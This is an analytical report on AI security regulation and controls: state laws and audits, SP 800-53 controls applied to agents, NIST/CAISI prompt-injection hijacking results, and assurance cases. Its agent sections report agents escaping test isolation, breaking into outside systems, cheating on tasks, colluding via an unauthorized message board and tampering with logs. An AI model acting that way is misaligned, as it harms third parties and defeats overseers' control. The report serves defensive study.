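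California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to *frontier* developers, which train the most powerful models. The largest must publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks. In 2026, Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, that also requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The audit applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit provisions follow a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini.

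The audit covers security indirectly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes cybersecurity among the subjects that a developer's framework must address. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer follows that framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer must publish a summary of the results.

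Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from describing risk management to demonstrating that it works. That's right, but the developer sets most of the standard it is audited against. An auditor can check a framework that limits access to the model's weights to 40 named employees, but almost any arrangement would satisfy a promise of "strict access controls", which gives a cautious developer a reason to prefer the vaguer promise. The question about material gaps gives an auditor some grounds to object, but the auditor must be willing to challenge a paying client.

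The audit may also miss attacks on the products that most people use. California's law specifically covers how a developer secures unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. If auditors in Illinois interpret "cybersecurity" that narrowly, they could give a good report to a company whose chatbot obeys instructions hidden in an email.

Illinois may eventually accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process for designating federal laws, regulations or guidance whose requirements, including those on independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal audit that left out cybersecurity should not qualify as equivalent.

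California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. It would not itself require any company to hire an auditor or specify which security controls to examine. It would help by discouraging auditors from being lenient with the clients who pay them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

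Whether the promised audits cover security controls depends on what "internal controls" means. The term could include the permissions on a model's weights, or it could be limited to who reports to the board and how often. Each company has an incentive to agree with its auditor on the meaning that suits it. Signatories that train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year will have less choice from 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

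## Do the frameworks cover AI agents that take actions?

Most security rules for AI protect a system from outsiders, but an AI agent acts through tools and can also do damage from inside the system. SAFE-AI and its counterparts offer useful ways to limit an agent's permissions. They offer much less help with checking how the agent uses the permissions it needs.

### Target, route and source of harm

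Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens emailed invoices, compares them with purchase orders, and sends payments through its own login at the company's bank.

The agent is a target because anyone who steals its login can take money directly. It can also give an attacker without the login a route to the money, if a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeys it and makes the payment. The agent can also cause harm without any attacker. If a manager tells it to clear every overdue invoice by Friday, it might edit a purchase order so that a disputed invoice appears to match.

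Controls designed to catch intruders could easily miss the edited order, because the bank receives a valid login, the traffic goes to a permitted address, and the agent has permission for each step.

### SAFE-AI's row on excessive agency

Kressel and colleagues deal with agents mainly in a row called "Excessive Agency", which covers AI components with more tools, permissions or freedom to act than their work requires. The row lists least privilege (AC-6) and least functionality (CM-7) for the environment, adds separation of duties (AC-5) for the platform, and lists only CM-7 for the model.

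All three controls suit the payment agent. Under AC-6, the company could let it pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount. Under CM-7, it could remove tools the agent doesn't need, such as the ability to run code. AC-5 would stop the agent from both changing a purchase order and paying against it, which would prevent the problem on Friday.

The row's prose goes further, recommending that developers track which user authorized the agent's work, require human approval "for all actions", and have downstream systems check authorization themselves. I think the downstream check is the most valuable. If the bank refuses any payment above $5,000 without a second signature, a fraudster can't get a larger payment through just by persuading the agent to attempt it.

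But the row covers power that an agent doesn't need, and the payment agent does need to make payments. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge this in their note on residual risk, warning that even authorized capabilities can have unintended consequences that are hard to anticipate. The row also omits event logging (AU-2) and system monitoring (SI-4), so a company that used only this row might not find out what its agent had done. It doesn't list a control for human approval either. SP 800-53 has a control for human review of information flows (AC-4(9)), but SAFE-AI assigns it only to software bots that handle sensitive records.

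An assessor can fill some of these gaps with controls from the row on insider threats, which lists 12 for the platform, including SI-4 and limits on installing software (CM-11). Kressel and colleagues wrote that row about people, but an agent with a login and access to confidential files is in much the same position as an employee.

SAFE-AI's interview questions are weaker. One question under AC-6 is what prevents a language model from having excessive autonomy, and the template answer is a blank for "processes and procedures". Another, under session termination (AC-12), is how the system stops AI components from working after the user's session ends. That is sensible for a chatbot, but a company may want its agent to work overnight. The agent would then need a different limit, such as a maximum running time, and a named person who can stop it.

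### Can a person approve every action?

A person can approve every action if an agent prepares a few payments a day, but this becomes impractical when agents work for a long time. In one set of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later investigated, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If an agent asked for approval once a minute for 34 hours, someone would have to answer 2,040 requests. At 30 seconds each, that would take 17 hours.

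The quality of the approvals would probably also fall. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests has little reason to read the next one carefully. Individual requests can look harmless out of context. A manager might approve a correction to a purchase order in the morning and a payment in the afternoon without realizing that the correction made the payment possible.

A company could instead require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The payment agent could read invoices freely but would need approval to pay a new supplier, change a bank account number or edit an order. SAFE-AI hints at this approach in its row on manipulated documents, where it suggests either a person in the loop or a monitoring service that makes spot checks. Spot checks are reasonable for actions that someone can undo, but they are a poor safeguard for a bank transfer because the money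 may be gone before anyone looks.

### How often attackers can hijack an agent

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of indirect prompt injection against agents. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and then comes across data containing a malicious instruction. CAISI counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the malicious task.

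The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to attack on AgentDojo. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company that uses the agent.

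The model was the same throughout, so the rise from 11 to 81 percent came from the change in attacks. A supplier that tested only familiar attacks could truthfully report the lower figure and still mislead its customers about the product's security. Assessors should ask whether the testers designed any attacks specifically for the product.

CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent on one attempt and 80 percent when CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The lower result means that some attacks remained difficult even with repetition, while others must have succeeded nearly every time. An average can therefore understate the risk from the most serious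 attacks. In this group, getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy and potentially very damaging.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports later results for stronger models, from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

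These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 81 percent, which is for the single strongest attack, while the competition's figures include every participant's failed attempts. Even the lowest rate leaves considerable risk if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.5 percent success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries, and the payment agent might receive that many invoices in a day. At 8.5 percent, the attacker would need about eight tries.

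Participants hijacked every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not always more resistant, so a buyer can't assume the newest model is the safest. Attacks that worked on resistant models were also likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way around.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model developed by Reflection. A separate challenge with prizes targets finished agent products as well as the models inside them. Its results could be more useful to an assessor because they would reflect permissions and other safeguards around the model.

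### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, agents at two leading laboratories broke into other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. No outside attacker had hijacked them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests that were supposed to run without internet access. In July, agents bypassed that restriction and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were largely trying to cheat on difficult tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board.

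Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The models had instructions to attack fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

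Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they had written.

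Outside checks matter because companies have an interest in how the public understands such events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers six days of work at OpenAI, which could redact parts of the report. The report states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic has agreed to a longer investigation by METR, the evaluation organization where Wijk and Cotra work.

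### Which assumptions failed

Neither company organizes its account by SP 800-53 control, but the failures correspond to several familiar ones:

| Control | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared internal service. Anthropic's testing partner had left a connection open. | The test environment was sealed |
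| Least privilege (AC-6) | The shared service at OpenAI had wider access than the agents that used it | An agent's own permissions limit what it can reach |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | One OpenAI agent treated another agent's go-ahead as authorization | A second agent is an independent check |
| System monitoring (SI-4) | OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterward. | Tests need less supervision than products |
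| Protection of audit information (AU-9) | OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs | The system under test will leave the evidence alone |

The separation-of-duties failure matters to any company that plans to have one agent approve another's work. Even with different logins, the payment agent and an approving agent might make the same mistake, especially if they use the same model. They could also influence each other through messages. A person, or a fixed rule in the bank's software, is a better second check for a large payment.

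Incident response, a gap in both SAFE-AI and NIST's outline, also failed. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

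Both companies claim that monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. These tests used incidents the companies already knew about, so the monitors may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore check an agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning.

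### What has been added for agents

NIST plans an overlay for agents working alone or in groups but has no draft yet. The OpenAI incident suggests that the two cases will be hard to separate. An organization that designed its agents to work alone could choose the single-agent guidance even though the agents were able to communicate.

NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions ordinary measures such as least privilege and *zero trust*, under which a system checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It also mentions newer measures, including an *instruction hierarchy*, which involves training a model to prioritize its developer's instructions over text from less trusted sources. This training may reduce hijacking, but it still relies on the model's behavior.

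The newer ATLAS techniques, such as planting text in an agent's memory, help an assessor consider the agent as a target or a route for an attack. They are less useful when the agent causes harm without an outside adversary, as in the laboratories' incidents. OWASP's verification standard also has requirements for agents. The requirement to change their credentials regularly limits how long a stolen login is useful, but it wouldn't stop the payment agent from misusing its current login. AIUC-1 is a private certificate specifically for agents.

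Some of the most specific guidance comes from one of the laboratories involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to do the following when they run cybersecurity tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Isolate the test environment from the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
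- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is in and out of scope, as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The advice on wording is easy to apply elsewhere. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" still sets a clear limit. Anthropic's experiments give this advice some support. When researchers replayed one incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Another model stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so a written scope can't replace a technical barrier.

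### Do agents need new controls?

The case for relying on ordinary controls is strong. NIST considers SP 800-53 a common foundation for managing AI risks with methods similar to those used for other software. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its models got into the outside organizations by basic means, such as weak passwords, so better security at those organizations could have stopped the models, whatever they were trying to do.

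The OpenAI incident is harder to explain as a failure to apply the basics. OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the agents got past it by combining unknown flaws. Isolation is also of limited use for many commercial agents. The payment agent has to read email from strangers and contact a bank, so it can't do its job without a connection. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

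Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, argued in its reply to NIST that agents could pose threats that ordinary software does not, potentially including loss of human control. The reply, summarized in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, recommends faster progress on evaluations that detect such behavior. The laboratories' incidents support this recommendation. Anthropic admits that its checks before release didn't warn it of misbehavior this severe. In a later simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The models may behave differently on real systems, but a difference this large would still be relevant to a company choosing an agent.

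The models in these incidents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, so the results don't mean that every customer's agent is likely to start hacking. In its own tests, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public ChatGPT product could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

I think ordinary controls should come first, but organizations should apply them to the agent as if it were an untrusted insider. Some apparently new requirements could then become guidance on existing controls. For example, SI-4 could call for monitors that can stop an agent, and AC-5 could specify that a second agent doesn't count as an independent approver. Measuring how an agent behaves when it can't finish its task is a bigger addition. None of SAFE-AI's 100 controls explicitly requires it, but NIST could add it to the enhancement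 on quality metrics (SA-15(1)). NIST's outline already uses that enhancement for resilience to attacks. For the payment agent, a tester could supply an invoice with no valid purchase order, set a deadline, and record how often the agent reports the problem instead of altering the order.

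## Does meeting the controls show that a system is secure?

A company can meet every control on a list and still have an insecure system. The list may leave out a risk, a control may work as designed but do little to stop attackers, or the assessor may not notice that a control has failed. Ruling out each of these problems takes different evidence. For example, a study showing that a framework lists every known attack would not show that its safeguards stop any of them.

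### Does the framework list the right risks?

This question is the easiest to study because a researcher needs only the documents. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited three of them line by line: NIST's AI RMF, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's privacy regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document separately and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They discarded the ones they couldn't agree on and rated the rest for probability (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4). Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of these and rejected 12.

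The audit produced 136 concerns, some of which would help an assessor directly. The AI RMF refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two organizations could apply very different limits and both claim to follow the framework. The ICO's toolkit suggests that organizations map where their data goes but doesn't require them to.

The headline result is much weaker. Madhavan and colleagues report that the AI RMF leaves 69.23 percent of the identified risks unaddressed, and they give higher figures for the other two documents. But their formula counts a concern as "unaddressed" if they rated it high or extremely high, so it measures the share of concerns they considered serious, not how many risks a document covers.

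The percentages also don't match the counts in the same paper:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

When the percentages are calculated from the counts, all three documents are within three points of each other, but the published percentages make the ICO's toolkit look clearly worse than the AI RMF. Madhavan and colleagues kept the published percentages in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

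Their Attack Vector Potential Index is supposed to measure exposure to attack. For each root cause, such as ambiguous wording, it multiplies the cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and adds up the results. ALTAI has the highest index, 0.51. Of its 28 concerns, 19 come from under-defined processes, 5 from ambiguous wording and 4 from weak data protection. If the average risk per concern is the same for each cause, the index is (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)², which is 0.51. The index therefore mainly measures whether a document's flaws have the same cause, so a document with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the maximum.

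The average "root cause" score depends only on how many root causes a document has. The scores for the individual causes are shares that add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI has three causes and averages 0.33, while the other two documents have four each and average 0.25. Madhavan and colleagues interpret ALTAI's higher average as a sign that its weaknesses are more concentrated, but the average doesn't measure concentration.

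Even without these numbers, the list of concerns supports the narrower conclusion that a company shouldn't rely on any of these three documents as its security guide. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents were never meant for that. The audit did not cover SP 800-53 or SAFE-AI, and it doesn't show that following the three documents has harmed anyone. One incident cited to illustrate the AI RMF's flaws, the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem, happened eight years before NIST published the AI RMF.

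### An average of 74.4 percent

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* comes closer to addressing whether SP 800-53 has enough controls for AI, which is the question that matters for SAFE-AI. The free, open-source project estimated how well SP 800-53 covers each of the 243 clauses in that version of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, and the average coverage was 74.4 percent. The project rated coverage as full for 37 clauses, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for 2.

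The project's estimates are higher for documents on ordinary security. *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, on a widely used international set of controls, gives an average of 85.8 percent, and *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* gives 85.3 percent. The difference is larger for full coverage. SP 800-53 fully covers 66 of the 93 ISO clauses but only 37 of the 243 AI clauses. General security controls apply to AI but often leave out something specific to models, which fits with how little SAFE-AI lists in its row on evasion.

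However, the average could hide a serious gap. Suppose a catalog covers 90 percent of each of eight clauses on subjects like passwords and backups, but only 10 percent of each of two clauses on poisoning and prompt injection. Its average would be 74 percent. The AI Controls Matrix has 21 clauses on encryption and its keys and 13 on model security, so encryption counts for more than model security in a simple average.

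The estimates for individual clauses are also less reliable than the decimal point suggests. Some of the explanations describe a different subject from the clause they accompany:

| Clause | What the explanation of the gap discusses |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning prevention and detection | Managing synthetic data |
| AI sandboxing | Attacking the system to find weaknesses |
| Prompt differentiation | Fairness, explainability and human oversight |

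The analysis of the clause on poisoning covers controls on personal information, record keeping and risk assessment. It doesn't mention input validation (SI-10) or monitoring (SI-4), which SAFE-AI lists for poisoned data. The estimate for that clause may therefore be far too low, or may apply to a different requirement.

Open Security Architecture calls its weightings an "informed estimate" and says qualified assessors should validate them before anyone uses them in an audit. In *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks*, the project counts 8,604 mappings, which are meant to save companies from repeatedly building the same comparisons. A rough mapping is good enough for a company that wants to know which existing evidence it might reuse.

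### Comparisons by a framework's own authors

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates Cisco's new framework, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists of top risks and the guidelines of AI companies on seven dimensions, including supply chains, the lifecycle and multi-agent systems. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven. Only three of the 28 ratings given to the other four are "Yes".

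Chang and colleagues work at Cisco, and several of the dimensions match the principles they used to design their framework, so it was likely to do well on them. In December 2025 they gave ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, three months after MITRE began adding techniques for attacks on AI agents. They also present the breadth of Cisco's list as an advantage, but 25 of its 112 most detailed entries are kinds of harmful content, such as profanity and disinformation. These matter to a company that runs a public chatbot, but they don't make the framework more complete on security.

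Other researchers who propose frameworks make similar comparisons. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) identifies a shortcoming in each of several existing frameworks before presenting its own method. It describes OWASP's list for language models as having no lifecycle methodology, whereas Cisco rates OWASP's lifecycle coverage as "Partial". *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares its approach with others on eight dimensions and criticizes some earlier scoring methods for depending on weights assigned by experts. Fixed rules would let two people get the same score from the same facts, but choosing the rules still requires someone's judgment.

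All these results depend on what the researchers count as one risk, how heavily they weigh it, and how much a control must do before they consider the risk covered. Reasonable people could make each choice differently. Comparing two lists also can't reveal a risk missing from both. If SP 800-53 and the AI Controls Matrix both omitted a new attack, the 74.4 percent figure would not change.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that AI security standards need to specify which components to protect, which threats those components face, and what protection is adequate. The coverage studies address components and threats. To judge whether protection is adequate, an assessor needs to know what a control achieves once it is in place.

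### Do the controls reduce the risk?

The most convincing evidence would be an *outcome study*, which compares what happens to similar organizations with and without a control. Kressel and colleagues don't report one for SAFE-AI's controls, and neither does NIST in its outline. The coverage studies don't measure outcomes either. In February 2025, Madhavan and colleagues wrote that no one had fully tested the assumption that compliance brings protection.

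Even a study of real breaches could mislead. Suppose 100 companies adopt a framework and report 12 attacks on their AI systems in a year, while 100 others report 8. The framework may have failed, or the adopters may have noticed more attacks because the framework required them to monitor their systems. A study could also make a framework look more effective than it is, because companies that adopt frameworks early may have larger security teams and would have suffered fewer breaches anyway. A fairer study would introduce a control at some sites before others, in random order, and monitor all the sites the same way.

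Some controls need less evidence of this kind because their effect follows from how the system works. If an assistant has no way to send mail, no prompt can make it forward any, and an assessor can confirm this by reading the code and checking the permissions. This reasoning fails if there is another route, as there was in the OpenAI incident.

The effect of other controls, such as a filter for malicious instructions, depends on how a model or filter responds to new input, so an assessor needs test results for them. The broken evasion defenses and CAISI's hijacking tests are reasons for caution, because both showed that resistance to known attacks can disappear when someone designs new attacks.

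A filter can also flag too many harmless documents. Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 documents a day, of which 10 contain malicious instructions, and its filter catches 90 percent of the malicious documents but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day the filter stops nine attacks, misses one and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. Staff who get that many false alarms may start releasing flagged documents without reading them. An assessor who marks SI-10 as satisfied because the filter is switched on won't learn how many attacks it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

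The company can get this information without waiting for a breach. It can run the same attacks with the filter on and off, then repeat the comparison using new attacks written by people who know how the filter works. The invented benefits agency made a simple comparison of this kind when it repeated its tests after removing hidden text from letters. The results measure one control's effect in one system, so another agency with a different model would have to run its own comparison.

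### Would an assessor notice a failed control?

A control that works most of the time is hard to distinguish from one that always works. Suppose an assessor tries 200 times to make an assistant reveal a restricted record, and it never does. If the assistant failed in 1.5 percent of attempts, the chance of 200 clean results would be 0.985^200, or about 5 percent. The assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent, but not that it is zero. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1 percent, the assessor would need about 3,000 clean results.

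This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Repeating 20 prompts ten times each provides less information than trying 200 different prompts, because the assistant may resist all 20 and fail on a twenty-first. An attacker also doesn't choose prompts at random, and will keep using one that works.

An agency could measure how well its assessors detect failures by copying a system, switching off ten controls without telling the assessors, and counting how many they find. If those who only interviewed staff found three and those who also tested the system found nine, the agency would know how much confidence to place in a report based only on interviews. It would also have to count false findings, because an assessor who marked every control as failed would find all ten.

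Some failures go unnoticed because each assessor looks at only part of the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that goes through separate safety and security reviews. The safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, and the security team attacks its software in the usual ways. Neither checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by putting a misleading pattern in front of its camera, so the robot passes both reviews despite being vulnerable to this attack.

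### From controls to claims

Kapusta and colleagues, from the Defense Department, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, propose starting from the claim that the whole system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and use evidence to build an assurance case for it.

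| | Control checklist | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | A list of safeguards | A claim about what the system will or won't do |
| The assessor asks | Is each control in place and working? | Does the evidence support each claim, and do the smaller claims add up to the top one? |
| A problem appears as | A missing or failed control | A claim with weak evidence, or a gap in the argument |
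| Comparing systems | Fairly easy | Difficult, because each argument is different |

The method has three phases. Developers first *prepare for assurance* by documenting the system, stating their claims, and deciding what evidence they need and who will review it. They then *establish assurance* by assessing the system, fixing problems, and reassessing it until the responsible people accept the case. While the system is in use, they *maintain assurance* by monitoring it, dealing with incidents, and reassessing it at regular intervals and after major changes.

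A developer could exploit the phrase "within its defined scope" by excluding malicious documents from the scope and then truthfully claiming that the assistant is safe within it. Kapusta and colleagues guard against this by requiring the description of the scope to include foreseeable misuse. Someone still has to decide what is foreseeable, but prompt injection attacks have been published for several years, so a developer could hardly call them unforeseeable.

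### A document assistant with a satisfied control

Kapusta and colleagues don't include a worked example, so this one is invented. A company has an assistant that searches its internal documents and answers employees' questions. Some records, such as disciplinary files, are restricted to the personnel department. The top claim is that *the assistant does not disclose restricted records to anyone who isn't allowed to see them*.

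| Smaller claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns only documents that the person asking may open | Review of the code that checks permissions; failed attempts from 30 employee accounts | Yes |
| The model hasn't memorized restricted records | Training records and the provider's contract, which forbids training on company documents | Yes, if the provider keeps to the contract |
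| Hidden instructions can't make the assistant send records outside the company | It has no email or web access, and its answers can't load outside links or images | Yes |
| Saved answers are as well protected as the records behind them | None | No |
| These claims stay true after updates | A rule that engineers must repeat the tests before each release | Yes, as long as they follow it |

The assessors have marked least privilege (AC-6) as satisfied. The assistant searches with the permissions of the person asking, and none of the 30 test accounts could open a disciplinary file.

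A personnel manager asks the assistant to summarize the quarter's disciplinary cases, which she is allowed to see. The assistant saves the summary, as it does every answer, in a folder that all employees can search. The next day, a salesman asks the assistant about a colleague. The search finds the summary, confirms that he is allowed to open it, and passes it to the model, whose answer mentions the colleague's written warning.

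AC-6 worked as designed, because the salesman never had access to the disciplinary file. But the permission applied to the file, and the summary was a new file containing the same information. The top claim is about the information, so the evidence for AC-6 supports only part of that claim.

A checklist could have revealed the problem. SAFE-AI also lists information flow enforcement (AC-4) as a control against the disclosure of sensitive information, and an assessor who applied it to saved answers would have seen where those answers went. But another assessor might have checked only the connection to the model's provider and marked AC-4 as satisfied too. The assurance case makes the omission easier to see because one row has no evidence.

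The company can fix the problem by giving each saved answer the strictest permissions of any document it draws on. An assessor can then request a summary from a manager's account and try to retrieve it from an ordinary one.

The developers could also have forgotten saved answers when they wrote the case, and every row in the table would still have looked fine. A reviewer can reduce this risk by assuming that a restricted record has leaked and listing every way the leak could have happened. Here, the reviewer would soon have asked where the assistant keeps its answers.

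### The dispute over checklists

Critics believe that checklists can make an organization less careful. Madhavan and colleagues warn that focusing on compliance gives a false sense of security, because weaknesses that a standard doesn't mention get less attention. They also point out that audits have traditionally used rewards and penalties to bring organizations up to a minimum, which gives them little reason to do more. A manager with a limited budget may put a control that an auditor will check ahead of one that would stop more attacks. These critics could cite the salesman's question, since the company could have shown him a clean assessment report.

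Defenders can reply that a minimum is worth having. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes standards as setting minimum expectations, and *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that shared baselines would "raise the defensive floor" across the industry. Assessors can also use the same checklist on many systems and repeat it later. An agency with several hundred systems can see which lack backups and check the next year whether the owners have added them. It would learn much less from several hundred assurance cases that each made a different argument.

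Checklists are also good at exposing basic failures that experts find boring. A team that spends months on an elaborate argument about its model's behavior could easily neglect the server's password. Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations partly through weak passwords, which any ordinary security checklist would cover.

Assurance cases have their own weaknesses. The developer usually writes the case and wants the system approved, so the case may omit unfavorable evidence. The reviewer must understand the system well enough to notice, but Carroll found that many authorizing officials lack the expertise to judge even the packages they get now. Kapusta and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk and the methods of testing to each organization. They concede that practical use requires more detail, and they present no evidence that systems with an assurance case fail less often.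 Their method therefore leaves the second of the three questions, whether the safeguards reduce the risk, as open as a checklist does.

The critics are right that a list of satisfied controls doesn't prove a claim about the whole system. The checklist needs an argument to go with it, but it is still useful as evidence. Kapusta and colleagues themselves want developers to reuse existing security and safety documents as evidence, partly to avoid repeating tests. For example, the assessors' finding on AC-6 would go unchanged into the first row of the document assistant's case.

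The extra work is easiest to justify where a failure would be serious. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes its approach to risk management only for high-risk, advanced AI systems. For ordinary systems, a company could write a short case for the one or two claims that matter most. The document assistant needs a short case because it can access disciplinary files, but the checklist could be enough for a chatbot that only answers questions about the cafeteria menu.
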